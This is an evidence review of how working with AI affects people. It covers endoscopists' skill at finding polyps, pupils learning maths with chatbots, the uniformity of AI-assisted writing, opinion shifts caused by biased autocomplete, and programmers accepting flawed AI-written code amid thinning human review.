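| Less experienced endoscopists' unaided detection | (none took part) | 31.9% → 36.3% |

The odds ratio is the odds of a detection after AI use divided by the odds before it, so a value below 1 means detection became less likely. The two odds ratios in the table are not adjusted for differences between patients, though adjusting hardly changes the Polish one.

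The intervals overlap considerably. For the experienced Norwegian group, the lower limit of 0.76 corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss of up to five points. The smallest loss in the Polish interval is under two points. A true loss of three or four points would fit both sets of data, and the difference between the two odds ratios could be due to chance (p is about 0.08). Pedersen and colleagues planned for enough procedures to detect a five-point change, so their finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a smaller one.

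The studies also measured different things. The Polish study measured the share of patients in whom endoscopists found at least one adenoma, including adenomas as small as 3 mm, which the Norwegian study did not count. Both results could be correct if endoscopists who are used to software mainly miss tiny polyps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that likewise calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, reports that many of the extra adenomas found with software are tiny.

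Pedersen and colleagues favor timing as the explanation for the difference. The Polish endoscopists worked alone on one day and with the software on another, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps habits of attention suffer while people alternate and recover once they stop using the software. This is plausible, and it would mean that the Polish doctors had lost concentration rather than skill. But the Norwegian result for the final phase was an average over many procedures, which would dilute a dip in the first few weeks.

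The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Its experienced endoscopists found polyps in 26.7% of patients while using the software, no better than they had done without it. Some may have disliked or ignored the software, in which case they were unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The less experienced group did benefit at first, with detection rising to 39.5%. But by the final phase they had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. They were also seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes tend to raise detection. Their apparent improvement almost disappeared after adjusting for which endoscopist did each procedure. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

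*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a hospital that had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. Since the software stayed in use throughout, this counts against the idea that alternating between aided and unaided work is enough to make unaided detection fall. However, the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study was not randomized and that three years of practice may have concealed some loss of skill.

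This evidence makes a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least after only months of use. A loss of a few points, or a temporary one, is still possible. None of the three studies reports which polyps the software would have missed in the unaided procedures, so they can't show whether endoscopists had come to miss the same ones.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

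Randomized trials give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. (A later version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then took a short exam without notes or laptops.

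During practice, some classes had only their books. Others could use GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was set up to give hints and not the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected pupils to make.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
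|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

(The figures for the two chatbots add their estimated effects to the scores of the pupils with books.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, but the pupils who used it did not think they had learned less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores, though its users thought they had done better. The trial can't show whether the hints or the correct answers made GPT Tutor safer, because the tutor had both.

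These pupils were still learning the skill, so they had not lost it. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and a pupil who copies the reply gets very little practice.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether pupils learned the chatbot's mistakes, which they could do because GPT Base was often wrong. When they gave it each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time and made errors of logic 42% of the time. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. If pupils had learned faulty reasoning from GPT Base, those who used it should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it usually got wrong.

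On the practice problems, the benefit of having GPT Base was 45 points smaller on a problem where its logic always failed than on one where it never did. On the corresponding exam problems, the difference was only 3 points and could easily have been due to chance. The same calculation for pupils with GPT Tutor, which rarely made mistakes, gave a difference of 9 points, so gaps of this size are not good evidence that pupils had picked up errors.

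This is one of the few direct tests of carry-over outside the laboratory, and it found no sign that pupils went on repeating the AI's errors. But it measured scores, so it would have missed pupils who replaced their own mistakes with the chatbot's. The carry-over in the tissue experiments may have depended on the AI making the same error consistently, whereas GPT Base could be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pupils who copied its answers without reading them also had little chance to learn its reasoning, whether sound or faulty.

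### Giving up sooner

Newer experiments show that people can do worse alone even after help from an AI that makes no mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and in the fraction experiments the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

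| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap fell to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

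In all three experiments, people who had used AI skipped more problems than those who hadn't, and this difference was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so much of the gap probably came from AI users trying less hard. The rest may come from practice, since the people without AI had worked through all the earlier problems themselves. Participants received the same payment whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had less reason to keep trying than a doctor treating a patient has.

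How people used the AI seems to matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the short test at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who preferred answers may have been less interested in the task all along.

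Some AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that people learned more mathematics with help written by ChatGPT than with no help. The harm in the other trials therefore doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of learning with AI.

Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after the help stopped. They cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates had a longer-lasting disadvantage after coursework with AI. Software engineers have also learned less from a task when they had an AI assistant. But neither Bastani and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues went on to give people wrong advice, so their trials don't show whether weaker skill made anyone easier to mislead.

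Studies of brain activity add little evidence on this question. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou mentions, used electroencephalography to record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. People who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest "neural engagement". The main problem is that people who get help with an essay have less to do while writing it, so their brain activity would probably be lower whether or not any skill was fading. Liu and colleagues also count the study among those with small samples. To find out whether skill fades, researchers need to test how well people write later without help.

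### Which skills can safely lapse?

Losing some skills does little harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

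This is a strong argument where people need the old skill only as a fallback. Suppose endoscopists found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had software, and now find them in 31% with it and 22% without it. Patients are better off on average as long as the software runs in more than two-thirds of procedures. A hospital with reliable equipment could reasonably accept the loss of unaided skill. Where a failure would be catastrophic, it makes sense to keep practicing the old skill. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to rely less on autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed.

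The argument fails when people need the skill to check the machine, because losing the skill then causes harm even while the machine is working normally. Suppose software finds 80 of every 100 polyps, and a skilled endoscopist finds 14 of the 20 it misses, for a total of 94. If her skill declines and she finds only 4 of the 20, the total falls to 84. That may still be well above what she ever found alone, so the hospital's figures would look like a success.

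Chehade's example also differs in how visible the errors are. When surgery goes wrong, the patient bleeds or falls ill, so the surgical team can see there is a problem even if they don't know the older technique. A missed polyp may cause no symptoms for years. When an error is harder to notice, catching it depends more on someone who could have done the task without the machine.

Checking work doesn't always take all the skill needed to do it. A person who has forgotten long division can still check an answer by multiplying, and someone who could never have written a contract may notice that it names the wrong buyer. Where checking is easier than doing, it may not matter if people lose the ability to do the work, as long as they can still check it. But checking a visual search for omissions requires searching again. An endoscopist can find out that the software has overlooked a polyp only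 by searching the bowel herself.

Another machine could take over the checking, but only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the first one's. Kohli's panel of nine language models was worth little more than two independent judges. Someone would also have to decide which machine was right when they disagreed. In Tanner's article, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain and how to train the next generation. The second question may be harder, because Chehade's younger colleagues had never learned open surgery. A profession can lose a skill this way, as the people who have it retire without passing it on.

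## Does writing with a model make people write and think alike?

In most experiments, people who write with the same model produce texts that are better on average but more alike. Assistants that favour one side of an issue also shift their users' opinions, usually without the users noticing. It is much less clear how long either effect lasts after people stop using the model.

### How researchers measure similarity

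Suppose a city asks four residents how to reduce traffic, and a panel rates each proposal out of 10. The residents first write alone, then with help from the same model.

| Resident | Alone (rating) | With the model (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Staggered office hours (3) | Cheaper buses (6) |
| B | Cheaper buses (4) | Cheaper buses (7) |
| C | Car-free streets near schools (5) | Cheaper buses (7) |
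| D | Evening deliveries to shops (6) | Evening deliveries to shops (7) |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 2 |

Every resident has a better proposal than before, but the city has fewer options. If the bus company has no spare buses, three of the four proposals fail instead of one.

One way to measure this loss is to count distinct ideas. Researchers list the main points of each text, group points with nearly the same meaning, and divide the number of groups by the total number of points. The result depends on how similar two points must be to count as one.

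Word overlap is a simpler measure. Researchers count how often the same phrases recur across texts, or find the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. But word overlap misses paraphrases such as "make buses cheaper" and "cut fares on public transport", which have no words in common.

Embeddings cope better with paraphrase. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

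similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. Different embedding models give different scores for the same texts, so a score of 0.5 in one study can't be compared with 0.5 in another.

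None of these measures shows whether people think alike. Two residents who use the same model to polish letters for and against a bus lane may write in the same style but still disagree. Two others may both oppose the lane, one because of the cost and the other because of the trees. An embedding mixes style, content and opinion, and it may rate "we should build the lane" and "we should not build the lane" as close because they have the same subject. To measure opinion, researchers have to ask the writers or have people judge which opinion each text expresses.

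*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform but left its core content the same. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a study of 6,875 student essays, AI improved the essays' quality and made them more alike in some features of their structure. But the essays became more varied in two other features: how many perspectives they considered, and how they moved between abstract and concrete points.

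### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

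Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by 9.0%. Writers who had scored lowest on a short creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range. Stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to those ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on them.

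The stories could become both more novel and more alike because each reader saw only six, and a plot can seem fresh to someone who doesn't know how many other writers have used it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, later experiments with humorous captions and collaborative storytelling also found better individual work but less variety.

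An earlier experiment with essays shows that the choice of model matters. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a model trained further on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

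| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

(The second row uses one of four thresholds for treating two points as the same. InstructGPT's essays had the fewest distinct points at all four.)

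Writing with InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, but writing with GPT-3 did not, so working with a language model does not always reduce variety. InstructGPT probably had this effect because its suggestions were more alike. Each time a writer asked for help, the model offered five possible continuations, and InstructGPT's five overlapped nearly twice as much as GPT-3's.

The phrases that writers typed themselves were no more repetitive than those they typed when working alone. The extra repetition came from text they accepted from InstructGPT. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the writers began to think like the model, although they spent only about 15 minutes on each essay.

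A model can also make one group of writers write more like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. The participants described a favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

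The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing (by 0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing (by 0.12).

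Some of this change was in content. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who wrote with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Style seems to have changed too. The email task didn't involve culture, but a simple classifier could identify the writer's country from the emails 82.9% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it.

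The suggestions also gave the Indian participants' essays a more varied vocabulary, about as varied as the Americans'. Each text can therefore gain a more varied vocabulary while the differences between groups of writers shrink. The evidence is less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from only 118 people.

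### How large is the loss of variety?

Two meta-analyses found that people produce less varied work when they use AI, but their estimates of the effect differ in size. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) drew on 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found a large fall in the diversity of ideas (g = −0.86). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version of that paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports a much smaller average effect of 0.334 standard deviations.

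The effect depends on the task, which is one reason for caution about any average. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the newer analysis found the strongest effect when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The effect was weaker for more open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Essays and artworks published after AI tools became common were also slightly less varied, but few studies have tested this.

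Models resemble one another, which may limit how much variety people keep by using different ones. Dolan describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same tests of verbal creativity to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers raised the randomness of the chatbots' output, they got nonsense.

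*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found less variety among AI-generated ideas than among human ideas in all five datasets it examined, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), new content accumulates more slowly in collections of AI texts than in collections of human texts, even when researchers change the prompts to encourage variety.

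Better prompts can still increase variety in particular features of writing. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, AI reduced the variation in how deeply essays developed their arguments, but a more specific prompt to the same model increased it. A language model evaluated the essays, so the result needs checking with human graders. Another option is to give each writer several assistants with different roles. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that this could expose people to more possibilities, though it could also distract them.

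### An assistant that takes sides

Similarity between people's stories doesn't show that they share a model's mistakes. Experiments on opinion come closer to showing this, because researchers can choose a model's bias and see whether its users' opinions move towards it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their text. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media for about half of these people and criticise it for the others.

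Other people then judged what each sentence argued. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant that it is bad.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The effect was largest among people who wrote quickly, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

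Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction, and each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Jakesch and colleagues randomly gave people one of two versions of a model with opposite biases, and people's later survey answers leaned towards the bias of the version they had used. This is close to the ideal design for studying carry-over, but the survey came only minutes later, and an opinion about social media isn't an error like a missed tumour.

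The bias was also stronger than an ordinary assistant's would be. When the researchers first gave GPT-3 a single instruction to favor one side, its suggestions began to follow the writer's view if the writer argued firmly for the other, so the researchers had to repeat the instruction throughout the text. Without such instructions, an assistant may be more likely to reinforce what a writer already believes.

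Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

### Warnings about a biased assistant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives a detailed account of the experiments.

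The suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The list had less effect, so the assistant's influence did not come only from the information in its arguments. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. This evidence is weaker because those users chose to reject the suggestions, but it suggests that deleting a model's words may not undo their influence.

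In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not move. Differences in the groups' starting opinions therefore can't explain the result.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions, although warnings helped people in one of the tissue-classification experiments. People who know that an AI's labels are sometimes wrong can check the next sample, but they may have no comparable way to check whether their opinions have moved. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about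 three-quarters of the people with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, who worked on these experiments and the earlier one, now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

Nobody knows exactly how the influence works. In the 2023 experiment, the effect was present from the first sentence, which counts against gradual persuasion by the assistant's arguments, because that effect should have grown as people wrote. People may instead change their opinions to match what they have written, or they may recall the assistant's arguments more easily when they take the survey.

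The assistant also affects which arguments people consider. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from those an opinionated assistant had suggested. Similarly, a safety inspector who drafted a report with a model that never mentioned fire exits might check every sentence and agree with all of them, yet still not think of the exits.

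*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier evidence that whole paragraphs can affect writers' opinions more than shorter suggestions do. Models now draft entire documents, so the autocomplete experiments could understate how much models influence writers. The experiments could also overstate it, because most models don't have hidden instructions to argue for one side.

### After the model is gone

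Only a few experiments have tested whether writers stay more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week, such as thinking of unusual uses for a pen. About half could use ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days, and again about a month later.

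ChatGPT made the students' ideas more novel and useful while they had it. On the seventh day, their work was no better on nearly every measure than that of the students who hadn't used it. But their ideas remained more alike. Average similarity was about the same in both groups at the start (0.35 and 0.36), and after a month it was 0.39 among the students who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others.

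If this is right, the harm from using the model outlasted the benefit. However, the study was small, and the final test covered only uses for a sponge. Students took that test in a follow-up survey rather than a supervised laboratory session, so some may have consulted ChatGPT without saying so, perhaps especially those who had spent a week using it. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs in a few of the studies they combined that the effect persists, but they regard this evidence as preliminary.

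The evidence is stronger for individual words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot would use, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

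Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. They had picked up its word choices without any reason to think those words were better, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a network's bias about faces. The shift was about as large as in experiments where people talk to other people, so it may not be specific to AI, though only an AI can talk with millions of people.

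### Has AI changed how people talk?

ChatGPT's early versions overused words such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", so researchers can look for these words in what people write and say. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while similar words that it does not overuse became 4.5% less common. In eight of the languages, however, the AI-associated words became less common.

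Undisclosed AI use could explain much of that rise. A reporter who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot can put "delve" in the newspaper without adopting the word herself. Speech is a better test, since people can't paste words into a conversation.

Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes, after using software to exclude those that sounded scripted. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more common. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less common.

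Some hidden AI use may remain. The software that identified scripted speech was about 90% accurate, and a host who speaks freely may still use questions that a chatbot wrote. But hidden AI use is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

A more serious alternative is that these words were already coming into fashion. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but many of them were already becoming more common before 2022. Models may have learned the trend from people and amplified it. To test whether an existing trend had just continued, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. They found no comparable acceleration. Fashion alone therefore doesn't explain the timing, although it may help explain which words ChatGPT came to overuse.

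People may also have learned the words from one another. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can pick up "delve" from a colleague who has, and the podcasts don't show who learned it from whom. The model would still be the original source, but its influence would reach people who avoid AI. A comparison between users and non-users would then miss whatever the non-users had picked up second-hand.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then, newer versions of ChatGPT used it less, and many people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

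## Do programmers let the model's mistakes through?

In experiments, programmers have submitted insecure code that their AI assistant wrote, and those who let AI write their programs understood them less well. But at one company, developers did not undo a larger share of changes after AI came to write most of the code. That is much more reassuring about obvious failures than about mistakes that the code, its tests and its reviewer all share.

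### From writing code to checking it

Many programmers now tell an AI agent what they want, let it edit the files, and then decide whether to accept the result. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Earlier in the year, The Decoder quoted an Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic sells coding tools and uses them heavily, so most other companies probably have AI write less of their code.

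The figure doesn't show who checks the code, or how. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of developers, 89.8% said they always or often verify the AI's code. More relied on reading the code (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%), so the most common check depends on the reviewer's judgment. One developer who used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology could check what the program did but not its code.

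Programmers may also be losing other ways to notice a mistake. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said they read less documentation when they work with AI, discuss fewer problems with colleagues, and step through code with a debugger (a tool for watching a program run line by line) less often. They also said they lose track more often of what their code is supposed to do. These are only their impressions, but documentation, colleagues and debuggers can all reveal a model's mistakes, and a programmer who consults only the model goes without these checks.

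### One mistake in three places

Suppose a clothes shop wants a new rule on its website: "Members get an extra 10% off sale prices." A £100 coat is in a 20% sale, so it costs £80. The shop wants members to pay 10% less than that, which is £72. A programmer gives the rule to a model, which adds the two discounts together and writes code that takes 30% off the full price, so members pay £70.

She then asks the model for tests. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with an expected answer. The model works out the expected answers the same way it wrote the code, so the expected price in its test for the coat is £70, and the code passes. In its summary of the change, members get 30% off in total. She reads this with the shop's sentence in mind and it seems right, so the mistake goes through and the shop loses £2 on every coat.

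Fifty more tests based on the same misreading would also pass, so treating each one as new evidence would make her overconfident. She would be more likely to catch the error if she worked out the price herself before looking at the code, but she might still miss it, because people also add percentages when they shouldn't.

### Accepting flawed code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested 47 people, mostly students, on five tasks where it is easy to write code that works but isn't secure. A random 33 of them could use Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. On the task of encrypting a message, 51% of the people with Codex submitted an insecure solution, such as a trivially weak cipher, compared with 14% of those without it.

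Another task was to add a student's name to a database. Codex often pasted the name straight into a database command, which lets an attacker enter a command instead of a name. Of the people with Codex, 36% submitted code with this flaw. Perry and colleagues say in their text that 7% of the others did so, but their breakdown of the answers gives 21%. With groups this small, a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be due to chance. Over all five tasks, after adjusting for experience, people with Codex submitted secure code less often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

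The results on confidence were more consistent. On every task, people with Codex rated their code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who submitted insecure code also trusted the AI more than those whose code was secure.

Tests did not always catch the model's mistakes. One participant received insecure code for signing a message, fixed an error that stopped it from running, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The tests checked only whether the code worked, and the participant apparently never thought to check whether it was secure. Neither the model's output nor the test results indicated a problem.

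Codex is long obsolete, so we can learn little about today's models from these error rates. A newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), looked at how well people understand what an AI has written for them. In it, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. About half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

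The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Beginners with the agent submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less. A manager could not have told from the finished code alone which of them was able to check it.

The students could not see their full code while answering, so their task was harder than a reviewer's. One of the four types of question showed them a piece of their code and asked how the website would change if that piece changed, which is close to what a reviewer does when judging an edit. The agent's users did not show the same weakness on these questions, so using the agent may have harmed their memory of the code more than their ability to reason about it.

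Experience alone may not keep professionals from letting the model's mistakes through. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional practice, links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding and concludes that seniority does not reliably make people good at working with AI. It also finds that shared team conventions can help people understand code they did not write.

None of these studies measured how many of an AI's defects reviewers catch. To do that, researchers would have to plant known defects in a program and randomly assign reviewers to read it with or without the model's tests and summary. They would also need versions with a person's mistakes, to see whether the AI's are harder to spot.

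### Twice the output, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to shared code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

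Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so He and colleagues are fairly confident in attributing an increase of about 1.5 times to its use, but not the full doubling. The pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller ones.

Reviewers could not keep up, and the company handed much of their work to AI:

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
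|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. The shares in the table imply that people commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, so they did more careful reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

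AI-written changes often get little human review in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations, where someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

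### Why few reversions can hide many errors

Although code received less review at the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. If AI had been adding many obvious faults to the product, developers would probably have had to undo more of its work. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

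But developers reverse a change only if someone notices that it is wrong and they decide to undo it instead of patching it. Suppose that AI doubles the share of changes with a defect, while less thorough review halves the chance that anyone notices each one. Suppose also that developers reverse half of the defective changes they notice and patch the rest.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
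| With a defect | 40 | 160 |
| Defects that someone notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reversed | 10 | 20 |
| Share reversed | 1% | 1% |
| Defects that nobody notices | 20 | 120 |

The share of changes reversed stays at 1% while the number of unnoticed defects rises sixfold. The shop's discount error would be one of those 120 defects. Nobody reverses a change that the tests, the reviewer and the summary all support, at least until a customer or an accountant checks the calculation.

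Another possible warning sign is the growth in bug fixes, which He and colleagues estimate at 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. They could not tell whether developers were fixing new AI-written mistakes or old ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This counts against the first explanation, but developers may not have noticed the new mistakes, in which case they would not have fixed them.

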